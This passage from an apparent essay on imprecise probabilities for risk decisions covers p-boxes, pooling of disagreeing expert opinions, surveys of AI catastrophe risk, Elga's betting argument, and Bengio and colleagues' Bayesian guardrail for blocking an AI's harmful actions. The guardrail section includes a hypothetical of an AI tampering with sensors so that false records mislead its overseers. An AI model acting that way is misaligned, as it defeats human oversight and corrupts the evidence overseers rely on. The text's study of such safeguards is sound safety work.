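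The assessors classed the risk as low if there was less than a 20% probability that the mink's fecundity would fall by 10% or more, as high if there was more than a 50% probability that it would fall by 20% or more, and as intermediate otherwise. EPA slides show the simulated curve with its lower and upper bounds, and label the risk "High" both for mink that forage only in the contaminated stretch and for mink that do only 10% of their foraging there. The p-box apparently did not change the classification.

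Other evidence agreed with it. Field surveys found few, if any, mink living in the contaminated areas, and in a feeding study, a diet with about 1% contaminated fish reduced young mink's survival to six weeks of age by 20%. The assessment is a weak test of whether bounds change decisions, because the danger was severe and the simulation already used a pessimistic figure for the fish. A p-box is more likely to change a decision when the simulated risk is near a threshold. Moore recommends combining simulation with a method that separates natural variation from ignorance. Two simulated curves can look alike even if one is based on good data and the other on guesses, and further research would mainly improve the second.

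### Wide bounds, repeated variables and strange distributions

When Ferson presented this work in 2011, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan objected that the bounds people put on their inputs are almost always arbitrary. He argued that bounds wide enough to be sure of including the truth will probably give hopelessly wide results, while analysts who set narrower bounds can no longer claim to have covered every possibility.

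Ferson replied that many p-boxes follow from known constraints and involve no arbitrary choice. He added that if people know so little about a system that the result is vacuous, an honest analysis should reveal this. The two safeguards support him, because the bound of 10^-3 follows from their failure rates and nothing else, and it directs the agency to study shared causes. O'Hagan's objection has more force when a p-box depends on a largest possible value. Nobody may have observed a value near that maximum, so somebody has to choose it. (Whether bounds this wide would ever let a system operate is a question for a later section.)

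Bounds can also be wider than the evidence requires when the same variable appears more than once in a calculation. Suppose harm occurs if components A and B both fail or if A and C both fail, and each component fails with probability at most 0.001. Applying the Fréchet bounds to each pair gives an upper bound of 0.001, and adding the two gives 0.002. But harm requires A to fail, so its probability is at most 0.001. Rewriting the condition as "A fails, and B or C fails" gives this tighter bound because A now appears only once.

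That error is at least on the safe side, but an analyst who assumes independence when a variable is repeated can greatly underestimate the risk. If two safeguards have separate sensors but share a power supply, and each of these three parts fails with probability 0.001, each safeguard fails with probability of about 0.002. Treating the safeguards as independent gives a probability of about 0.000004 that both fail, but a power supply failure disables both and has probability 0.001.

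Rewriting is not always possible in a large model. When Jon Helton asked about this, Ferson acknowledged that repeated variables remained a challenge and a subject of research. Ferson knew of practical applications with many dozens of inputs, but none with many hundreds.

A p-box can also contain distributions that nobody believes. Suppose one model spreads a machine's vibration frequency evenly over 40 to 50 Hz, and another over 41 to 51 Hz. The machine is damaged if the frequency is between 45 and 45.5 Hz, which has a probability of 5% under both models. The p-box around them allows F to be as low as 0.4 at 45 Hz and as high as 0.55 at 45.5 Hz, so the upper probability of damage is 15%. A distribution that reaches this bound concentrates probability in the damaging band, which neither model supports.

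The extra distributions don't loosen the bounds on the probability that a quantity exceeds a single limit, because the edges of the p-box come from the original models. For other questions, analysts can add information about the mean, variance or shape to the p-box, though Moore warns that the method may not be able to use subtler information. With only two models, an agency worried about the damaging band can calculate its probability under each and report the higher one, 5%.

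## Sets built from disagreeing experts

For many harms, an agency has no test record or measured limits to work from, so it has to ask experts. Suppose five experts put the probability that a system will cause a serious accident within a year at 10^-6, 10^-5, 10^-4, 10^-3 and 10^-1. The agency can use the convex hull of these opinions as its credal set, which contains all five and every mixture of them. The upper probability is then 0.1, the highest answer, and the lower probability is 10^-6, the lowest.

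The usual alternative is a weighted average. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*, mention a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reactor accidents that gave every expert the same weight. Equal weights here produce about 0.02. Five experts who all said 0.02 would have produced practically the same number, so the average doesn't reveal that one member of the panel considers the accident 100,000 times as likely as another does. The convex hull does reveal it, because five identical answers would give a width of 0. (Whether one averaged probability would be good enough for decisions is the subject of the next section.)

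### One outlier

| Pooling rule | All five experts | Without the expert who said 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull (highest answer) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.02 | 0.00028 |
| Trimmed set (highest answer after dropping the top and bottom ones) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Geometric mean | 0.00016 | 0.00003 |

The upper probability of the convex hull is the highest probability that any one expert gives. Adding a sixth expert can only raise it or leave it unchanged, and adding a hundred more who say 10^-6 would not lower it. The average also depends mostly on the expert with the highest estimate, which accounts for about 99% of it.

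The geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five answers, is much less sensitive to the outlier. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) suggests geometric pooling as a compromise when two sources take opposite extremes and all the others agree, because the hull is then nearly vacuous despite the agreement. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the expert who said 10^-6 had said 10^-12, it would fall to 10^-5, and if that expert had said 0, it would be 0.

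The hull's bound holds if at least one expert has not underestimated the probability of harm, whereas the trimmed bound requires at least two such experts. If the outlier is right, trimming understates the risk a hundredfold. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, generally favour keeping a set of opinions, but accept that when nine out of ten equally qualified people agree, the tenth may have good reason to join them. An agency that drops the tenth answer makes that decision for the expert, perhaps without having heard the expert's reasons.

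### Consensus as common ground

Stewart and Ojea Quintana defend the convex hull with a distinction from Isaac Levi. People can reach a consensus at the end of an inquiry, because the evidence has settled their dispute, or look for common ground at the start, by suspending judgement on whatever they dispute. None of the five experts thinks the accident has a probability above 0.1, so the panel can rule out higher probabilities without taking sides. None of them believes an average of 0.02, so it is not common ground, and no evidence has settled the dispute in its favour.

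Elkin and Wheeler express the same idea in prices. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.40 and another gives it 0.55. Both would buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains for less than 0.40, and both would sell one for more than 0.55. They disagree only about prices in between, so 0.40 and 0.55 become the group's buying and selling prices. An agency that pools its experts' opinions this way sells insurance against a harm only at premiums that every expert accepts.

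The hull is also the same whether the agency pools the experts' probabilities before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 that a system has a dangerous flaw, and a test then produces a result that is nine times as likely if the flaw exists. Bayes' rule raises their probabilities to 0.9 and 0.5, and the hull runs from 0.5 to 0.9 in either order. The average is 0.70 if the agency updates first, but 0.79 if it averages first and updates from 0.3. Stewart and Ojea Quintana prove that the order never affects the hull as long as the experts agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

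If only the expert who said 10^-4 learns of a successful test, and moves to 10^-5, the upper probability stays at 0.1. Stewart and Ojea Quintana think this is correct because private information is not common ground. The agency should therefore circulate the evidence before it asks the experts for probabilities.

Nau (1999) objected in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* that a set which can only grow as experts are added reflects the least informative opinions, whereas a larger panel ought at least sometimes to give a more precise answer. Stewart and Ojea Quintana reply that larger groups naturally have less common ground, and that inquiry, not pooling, should reduce uncertainty. This is a good answer for a panel starting its work. But an agency that has to decide now may want to treat the experts' opinions as evidence, which requires some idea of how reliable each expert is.

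### Intersections

If the experts give intervals, the agency can instead keep only the probabilities that lie in all of them. *Generalising the Conjunction Rule for Aggregating Conflicting Expert Opinions* (Troffaes, 2006) explains this rule in terms of trust, with the agency accepting every bet that at least one expert would accept. Adding experts can narrow the set but never widen it.

However, the intersection may be empty. Suppose each of the five experts gives an interval from a hundredth of their figure to a hundred times it, capped at 1. The first four intervals overlap between 10^-5 and 10^-4, but the outlier's interval starts at 10^-3, so no probability lies in all five. An agency that accepted all their bets would face a sure loss.

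Troffaes warns that using the intersection when it is nonempty and the hull otherwise is unstable. If the outlier's interval started just above 10^-4, the intersection would be empty and the hull would give an upper probability of 1. If it started at exactly 10^-4, the intersection would be that single value, so a tiny change in one expert's answer would move the upper probability from 1 to 10^-4.

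Nau's own method avoids the empty set by giving each expert a limited betting stake and asking how much of it they would risk on each probability bound. An expert might risk the whole stake on a loose bound but only a fifth of it on a tight one. In his example, one expert gives an event a probability of at most 0.4 and another gives it at least 0.5. A customer who bets with both can guarantee a profit, but only 5% of the experts' combined stake. The size of this profit measures how badly the experts conflict. Experts with larger stakes have more influence on the result. The method produces a series of nested sets, one for each level of confidence, so an agency that wants a single upper probability still has to choose a level.

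### Weighting experts by their record

The best-known method for weighting experts by performance is the classical model, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke set out in 1991. The analyst asks experts questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each unknown quantity, the experts give three values that they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

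A calibration score measures how well the true values fit these statements. With 20 questions, an expert gets a perfect score of 1 if one true value falls below their range, one above it, and nine in each half. If five fall in each of these four regions, the score is about 0.00014. The model weights each expert by calibration multiplied by a score for how informative their ranges are, drops experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and averages the rest. An agency that prefers a set can instead take the convex hull of the distributions from the experts who pass the cutoff. If only the outlier failed, the upper probability in the example would drop to 0.001.

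The test questions, however, have to concern things that people can observe, and good calibration on component lifetimes may be only weak evidence of good calibration on a catastrophe that has never happened. Direct experience also accumulates slowly. If the outlier's figure is right and the yearly probability is constant, 29 years without an accident would have less than a 5% chance of happening. Testing the expert who said 10^-3 to the same standard would take about 3,000 accident-free years.

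Experts' answers to other questions can still show which experts to avoid. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013), a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. They put the probability of New Jersey at 0.85 and 0.9, which look equally sensible. But he has also asked them whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and the second professor is certain that he is. A rule that pools only the answers about New Jersey ignores this information.

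*Convex Imprecise Previsions* suggests adjusting each expert's prices for distrust before taking the envelope. Distrusting an expert widens the range around their figure, whereas in a weighted average it would reduce their influence. Distrust can therefore make the final bound more cautious, but it never removes the expert.

### When the experts agree on independence

Experts who disagree about the probabilities of two events may still agree that the events are independent. Elkin and Wheeler describe two forecasters who are both sure that a biased coin has nothing to do with the weather. One gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.40 and heads on today's toss a probability of 0.2, while the other gives 0.55 and 0.6. Averaging their opinions destroys the independence, as mixing did for the two safety valves in the first section. Anyone who adopted the average would raise their probability of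 rain from 47.5% to about 51% after seeing heads, and so should be willing to pay to see the toss.

Kyburg and Pittarelli give a betting argument against such mixtures. In their example, someone believes that repeated tosses of a coin are independent, with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.5, but sets prices using an equal mixture of the two extremes. A customer can choose a pair of bets on two tosses with an expected profit of $10 if the true probability is 0.3. But the expected profit is zero if the true probability is 0.1 or 0.5, so the mixture is a reasonable basis for prices if those are the only two possibilities.

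The dependence that a mixture introduces is sometimes correct. In another of Elkin and Wheeler's examples, two urns have the same contents. One person thinks that each holds 99 red balls and one white, and the other thinks the reverse. Each treats draws from the two urns as independent, but once they discover their disagreement, a red ball from the first urn is strong evidence that the second is mostly red too.

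Two safeguards from one manufacturer may be like these urns. Suppose one expert puts each safeguard's probability of failure at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.1, because they disagree about the manufacturer's quality. If the first safeguard fails, that is evidence for the higher estimate, so the second becomes more likely to fail too. The averaged probability that both fail is 0.005, while multiplying the averaged failure rates gives 0.0026.

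As with the valves, the mixtures leave the upper probability of a double failure unchanged, here at the pessimist's 0.01. Stewart and Ojea Quintana also show that the hull preserves a weaker form of independence, in which learning about one event doesn't change the range for the other. An agency that needs full independence can keep the separate opinions without their mixtures. It should still ask each expert about joint failures rather than multiply the highest figure for each failure. If one expert gives two failures probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, and another gives them 0.001 and 0.1, both put joint failure at 0.0001 under independence, but multiplying the two highest figures would give 0.01.

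### How far experts disagree about AI

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. The hull of these estimates is nearly vacuous, and their geometric mean is 0 because LeCun's estimate is 0.

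The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether discussion would bring people closer to agreement. It ran from June to October 2022 and, according to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, had 169 participants and four stages. Some participants were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 9%.

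Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the other group, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. Lack of exposure to the other side's arguments therefore does not fully explain the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a panel every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP. The 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 think-tank researchers. In a survey from May and June 2026, the panel estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median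 expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Separating the scenarios is useful because two experts may appear to disagree about danger when they really disagree about the speed of progress. But half of the experts answered at or above these medians, so the table does not provide an upper probability for the panel.

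Experts and superforecasters were closer on a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. LEAP provides little evidence yet on whether opinions converge over time. The institute first repeated a question in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and that question was about AI's overall effect on society, not catastrophe.

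### Who is on the panel

The highest answer depends partly on how many people the agency asks. Suppose 1% of all qualified experts would put a harm at 50% or more. A random panel of five has about a 5% chance of including one of them, but a panel of 277 has a 94% chance. The larger panel would almost certainly report a much higher upper probability, even though both panels are drawn from the same experts. Dropping the top 5% of answers largely solves this problem, because the 95th percentile stabilizes as a panel grows.

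Trimming does not help if the agency invites an unusual group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of this risk before the talk was about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. The Harvard question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may explain some of the difference, but people who attend such a talk are clearly not a random sample.

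The talk and discussion lasted about an hour and raised the median to about 70%. The change was smaller than the new median makes it seem, because people chose from broad ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their answer, and none raised it. An agency could therefore get different answers from the same people depending on whom they had just listened to.

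Restricting the panel to people familiar with AI safety could remove either ignorance or legitimate disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be less concerned because they have not met the arguments, or they may have ignored the field because they found its premises implausible, and the correlation does not show which.

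A narrow spread is no proof of knowledge either. Five engineers who learned from the same textbook may all give 10^-5 and all overlook the same fault. The agency can ask each of them for an interval and take the hull of all the intervals, as Stewart and Ojea Quintana suggest for experts whose own opinions are imprecise. That helps only if the engineers recognise their uncertainty. (Conflicts of interest in choosing the panel, and the difficulty of scoring interval forecasts, come up in a later section.)

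The spread of opinion is therefore better evidence of which possibilities deserve investigation than of how uncertain the agency should be. In the five-expert example, the agency should ask the outlier how the accident would happen. If the outlier answers that one power failure could disable every safeguard, engineers can test for that. The result may lead the outlier to lower the estimate of 0.1, or the other four to raise theirs.

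## Whether one averaged probability would do instead

A precise Bayesian can accept that models and experts disagree and still want a single number. If p₁, …, pₙ are the candidate models and w₁, …, wₙ are the probabilities that each one is right, the probability of harm is

p(H) = w₁p₁(H) + … + wₙpₙ(H)

When the weights are posterior probabilities, this average is the posterior predictive probability of harm. The weights already reflect doubt about the models, and Bayes' rule updates them as data come in. In the three-model example, using the average permitted an action that the maximum ruled out.

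### The case for averaging

The best argument for the average is that it gives the right long-run result if the weights are right. If a verifier then permits only actions whose average probability of harm is at most 1%, the expected share of permitted actions that cause harm is also at most 1%. The maximum gives a guarantee under each model separately, but using it means the agency refuses many actions that would almost certainly have been safe.

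One implausible model can also determine the worst case. Suppose a model with a weight of one in a million implies that an action will certainly cause a disaster. It adds only 0.000001 to the average probability of disaster, but it raises the maximum to 1. Anyone can invent such a model for any action, including doing nothing. The agency can leave it out, but then it has to decide how implausible a model must be to be excluded, which is a judgement about weights. A cut-off is also a crude way to use that judgement, because it ignores one model entirely while counting another in full when their weights are almost the same.

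The philosopher Jon Williamson makes a related objection. If the evidence is too weak to support an exact probability, it is probably too weak to support a set with exact boundaries, so perhaps one needs a set of sets, and so on. Williamson would stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection and answers that people should make their model of belief only as complicated as the problem requires. This is sensible, but it means that the set's boundaries are partly a matter of choice.

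### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. He imagines telling someone about two bets on an event H, then offering the bets one right after the other.

| Choice | If H happens | If H does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B only | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |
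| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

Someone who gives H an exact probability x values bet A at 15 − 25x and bet B at 25x − 10. Bet A is worth taking if x is below 0.6 and bet B if x is above 0.4, so at least one is worth taking whatever x is, and this person never refuses both. But if someone's probability for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of bet A runs from −5 to 12.5 and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10. Many decision rules for credal sets let someone with this range refuse both bets and miss the sure gain of 5 from taking both.

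Elga considers and rejects several ways to forbid this. The person could bet as if their probability were the midpoint, 0.45, but then they would have to value a ticket that pays $100 on H at exactly $45, and might as well have an exact probability. Refusing bet A could instead narrow their range to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would make bet B attractive. But the choice gives them no evidence about H, just as putting on a rain poncho gives the wearer no evidence of rain. A third rule would require people who refuse bet A to plan to take bet B and stick to the plan. But bet B pays the same whether or not anyone offered bet A first, so Elga thinks a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

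Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replied that a well-known rule, Gamma-maximin, already gives the right answer. It chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest. After taking bet A, the person in the example would also take bet B, because the two together pay 5 for certain while bet A alone might be worth −5. After refusing bet A, they would also refuse bet B, which might be worth −7.5. If they foresee this, their first choice is between 5 and 0, so they take both bets. Chandler proved that Gamma-maximin never leads someone to refuse both, whatever their range of probabilities for H, provided they are sure they will choose rationally, keep the same range and remember their first choice. He also showed that two more permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality, still allow people to refuse both.

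Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that Gamma-maximin escapes his argument but notes other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid information. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise probabilities bet unpredictably, which would undermine replies that depend on foreseeing one's own choices. The objection matters less for a verifier, because a procedure with a fixed rule and a fixed credal set is predictable.

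In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend the permissive rules, arguing that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires and that someone may reasonably refuse both bets. Once the person has refused bet A, the certain 5 is gone, and bet B alone is a gamble on an event they know little about. Bradley and Steele add that a similar argument would prove that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. Chandler's reply is more convincing, because Elga's bettor knows about both bets from the start and can foresee losing the 5.

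Other philosophers have designed new rules that forbid refusing both bets. Under Sarah Moss's rule, for example, a person acts on one member of the credal set at a time and rarely switches. *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories* (Bradley 2019) showed that this rule and two others cannot justify the usual preferences in Ellsberg's urn, which were a main reason for using credal sets. The three rules avoid the problem with Elga's bets by tying a person's choices to a single distribution, but no single distribution fits those preferences.

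Exact probabilities do not guarantee the certain 5 either. The University of Oxford's *Choosing from a point of view*, a lecture handout, notes that some risk-averse theories with exact probabilities can require people to refuse both bets in a similar pair. A verifier with a limit on harm can make the same mistake. Suppose losing 10 counts as harm, the limit is 1%, and H has a probability of exactly 0.5. Each bet alone has a 50% chance of harm, so the verifier refuses both even though it uses an average. It has to assess the two bets as a package to see that they are harmless together. A verifier that uses upper probabilities can do that too, and would find that the package has an upper probability of harm of 0. For safety, then, Elga's argument is mostly a reason to assess related actions together.

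### When the correct model is in the minority

An averaged probability can understate the risk of harm if the correct theory gets too little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions is like taking a vote, which the correct member may lose. If 99 of 100 members consider an action harmless and one is certain it will do harm, the average is 1%, even if that one is right. To be sure of not underestimating the risk, the committee must use the highest prediction.

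A precise Bayesian would reply that 1% is the correct figure, because each theory has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right. These weights come entirely from the prior, since all the theories fit the data equally well. If the true theory has weight w, the average is at least w times the true probability of harm, so it can be too low by a factor of up to 1/w, which is 100 when w is 0.01.

The errors also occur together. If the committee permits 1,000 actions of this kind, the averaged probability gives an expected total of about ten harms, but there is a 99% chance of no harm and a 1% chance of 1,000. A careful Bayesian can calculate this by treating the actions as a series. They would also change the weights after the first harm, but this helps only if that harm is not a catastrophe.

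### How the guardrail chooses its theories

Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail, a check that can block an AI's action before the AI carries it out. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio contrasts this guardrail, which estimates the risk of each action when it comes up, with ordinary tests, which are only spot checks.

The guardrail would block everything if it took the maximum over every conceivable theory, so it first removes theories that the data have made implausible. It ranks the theories by posterior weight, then keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is between 0 and 1.

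| Theory | Posterior weight | Combined weight so far | Weight ÷ combined weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0 |

If α is 0.1, the guardrail keeps theories 1 to 3 and reports an upper probability of 2%. If α is 0.03, it also keeps theory 4 and reports 50%. The average over all five theories is 2.3%. A guardrail with a large α can therefore be less cautious than an average, because it excludes the low-ranked theories.

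### Why the bound holds

The main theorem concerns the prior weight of the true theory, P(true), and the chance of failure that the agency will accept, δ. If

α < δ · P(true)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the guardrail's maximum, at any step or for any action.

The proof shows that data seldom count heavily against the truth. Let w be the true theory's current weight and q(z) the probability it gives to the next observation, z. Let m(z) be the average probability that all the theories give to z. Bayes' rule changes w to w·q(z)/m(z), so 1/w becomes m(z)/(w·q(z)). Since z really does occur with probability q(z), the expected new value of 1/w is

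Σ q(z) · m(z)/(w·q(z)) = Σ m(z)/w ≤ 1/w

The sum covers the observations to which the true theory gives positive probability, and the m(z) for these add up to at most 1, so 1/w never rises in expectation. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never drops below δ times its prior. In that case, if α is smaller than δ times the prior, the true theory always stays in the set, because the combined weight it is compared with is at most 1.

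The proof doesn't require independent observations, which matters because an AI's own actions affect what it sees next. The failure probability δ also covers the system's whole lifetime, so the agency does not face a new 5% risk with each action. But as with the ambiguity sets built from data, an agency that uses δ = 0.05 cannot claim an overall risk much below 5%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed distribution. After enough data, one can find the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and use that theory's probability of harm as the bound. The result does not specify how much data is enough.

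### What the theorem requires

With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 5 × 10^-5. The guardrail then keeps a theory until its weight falls to about a 20,000th of the combined weight. If δ is one in a million, α must be below about 10^-9.

When the theories have unequal priors, nobody can check the condition directly, since nobody knows which theory is true. The agency has to guess a lower limit for P(true). Suppose a theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, its prior is about 10^-30, and with δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 4 × 10^-32. The set could then contain a vast number of theories, and for almost any action, at least one would probably predict harm.

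The true theory also has to be among the candidates. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two false theories, one that gives heads a probability of 90% and one that gives it 10%. As the tosses continue, the posterior keeps swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. If heads causes harm, the true probability of harm is 50%, but the guardrail outputs 10% whenever the second theory is far enough ahead. The average would also be about 10% at those times, so a missing theory is no reason to prefer it.

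The set does better than the average when the data cannot distinguish two theories. Suppose one theory counts a harm when it happens, and a second counts it only when sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. If the prior gives the first theory 0.1% and the second 99.9%, and only the first counts tampering with the sensors as harmful, the average puts the probability of harm from tampering at 0.1%, however much data the system collects. A guardrail with a small enough α will very probably keep both theories and can block the first attempt at tampering. It has to block that attempt because, if it succeeded, the false records would favour the wrong theory.

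### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among the arms of a gambling machine without knowing their average rewards. Each of the 10 arms had a known list of ten features that were either on or off. An arm's average reward was the number of features that were on in both its own list and a hidden list of the same length, and each actual reward varied around that average with a variance of 1. Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, possible hidden lists is a theory.

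If a reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The threshold was about as high as the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps. The agent favoured arms it expected to give high rewards. The guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a rejection threshold C, and if it blocked all ten, the episode ended.

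The team compared four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes. The first used the maximum over the set, with various values of α. The second used the single cautious theory from the simpler result, even though the observations here were not independent. The third used the posterior predictive average, and the fourth used the true theory, which would not be known in practice.

| Guardrail | Deaths and reward |
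|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Almost no deaths when C was small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | No deaths when C was small; frequent deaths at larger C, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
| Set, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at larger C, because it blocked almost everything |
| Set, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes the opposite |
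| Set, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, because it rarely blocked an arm |
| Single cautious theory | About as cautious as the set with a low α |

Raising α generally increased both reward and deaths, but at C = 0.1 reward began to fall once α was high, because so many episodes ended early. Even perfect knowledge did not make C = 0.1 safe, because an agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

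The set was thus not clearly better than the average at the settings where it let the agent earn much. The theorem also gave no protection at those settings, because with 1,024 equally likely theories it guarantees nothing at any confidence level once α reaches 1/1,024, or about 0.001.

In a separate run, the agent chose arms at random, with no blocking and no deaths. For larger values of α, the set's maximum was at least as high as the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a 50% true probability of harm, the maximum was usually too low when α was large. A verifier can therefore have a high overall rate of correct bounds even if it usually underestimates the probability of harm from the most dangerous actions.

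The experiment's conditions were also ideal for the average, because the hidden list was equally likely to be any of the 1,024 and the agent's prior weighted them equally. A better test of the set's main advantage would give the agent a misleading prior. If the prior gave the true theory a tenth of the weight it deserved, an agency could keep the guarantee by making α ten times smaller, though this would block more actions. The average has no such adjustment, so someone would have to find and correct the weights.

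An agency could in principle calculate both the average and the upper probability from the same posterior, although Bengio and colleagues warn that finding the set is much harder than estimating the posterior. If the average is within the limit but the upper probability is not, permission depends on the weights used in the average, and the agency should be able to say where they came from.

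## Which decision rule turns an interval into permission

If the agency has a single probability of harm, it can choose the option with the highest expected value. A credal set instead gives each option a range of expected values, and these ranges often overlap. The four main rules for choosing between such options can give different answers.

### Six options and a coin

Troffaes compares the rules using a coin whose probability of heads, p, is known only to lie between 0.28 and 0.70. Someone has to choose one of six options, whose outcomes are measured in utility.

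| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected payoff over the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Gamma-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest, which is option 5. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known defence of the rule in 1989. One way to justify the rule is to imagine a game against an opponent who picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the player. The rule also matches the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's urn, because the bets on red and on "not red" have a higher guaranteed chance of winning than their alternatives.

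Interval dominance drops an option if its highest expected payoff is below some other option's lowest. Option 4 is worth at most 2.30 and option 5 is worth 2.35, so the rule drops option 4 and leaves {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. Its main advantage is that it needs little computation. According to Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and Benchmarking of Algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and Interval Dominance*, comparing k options takes 2k − 1 linear programs. Maximality takes k² − k, so 1,000 options would need 999,000 programs instead of 1,999. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a first filter, because it never drops an option that the other rules would keep.

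Maximality, Walley's rule, drops an option if a single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every member of the set. The ranges for options 1 and 6 overlap almost completely, but option 1 is worth 0.3 − 0.4p more than option 6, which is positive for every p up to 0.70. The rule therefore drops option 6. It also drops option 4, leaving {1, 2, 3, 5}. Walley bases the rule on his theory of prices. Somebody with this credal set would pay a little to exchange option 6 for option 1, so they prefer option 1. If they would not pay to exchange two options in either direction, they have no preference between them, and Walley sees no need for them to form one.

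E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi defended, keeps an option only if it is best under at least one member of the set. Option 2 is best when p is below 0.4, option 3 when p is between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 when p is higher, so only these three options remain. Levi's rule excludes option 5, the one option that Gamma-maximin selects, because it is never best. A defender of Gamma-maximin would answer that option 5 guarantees 2.35, while each of the others might be worth less.

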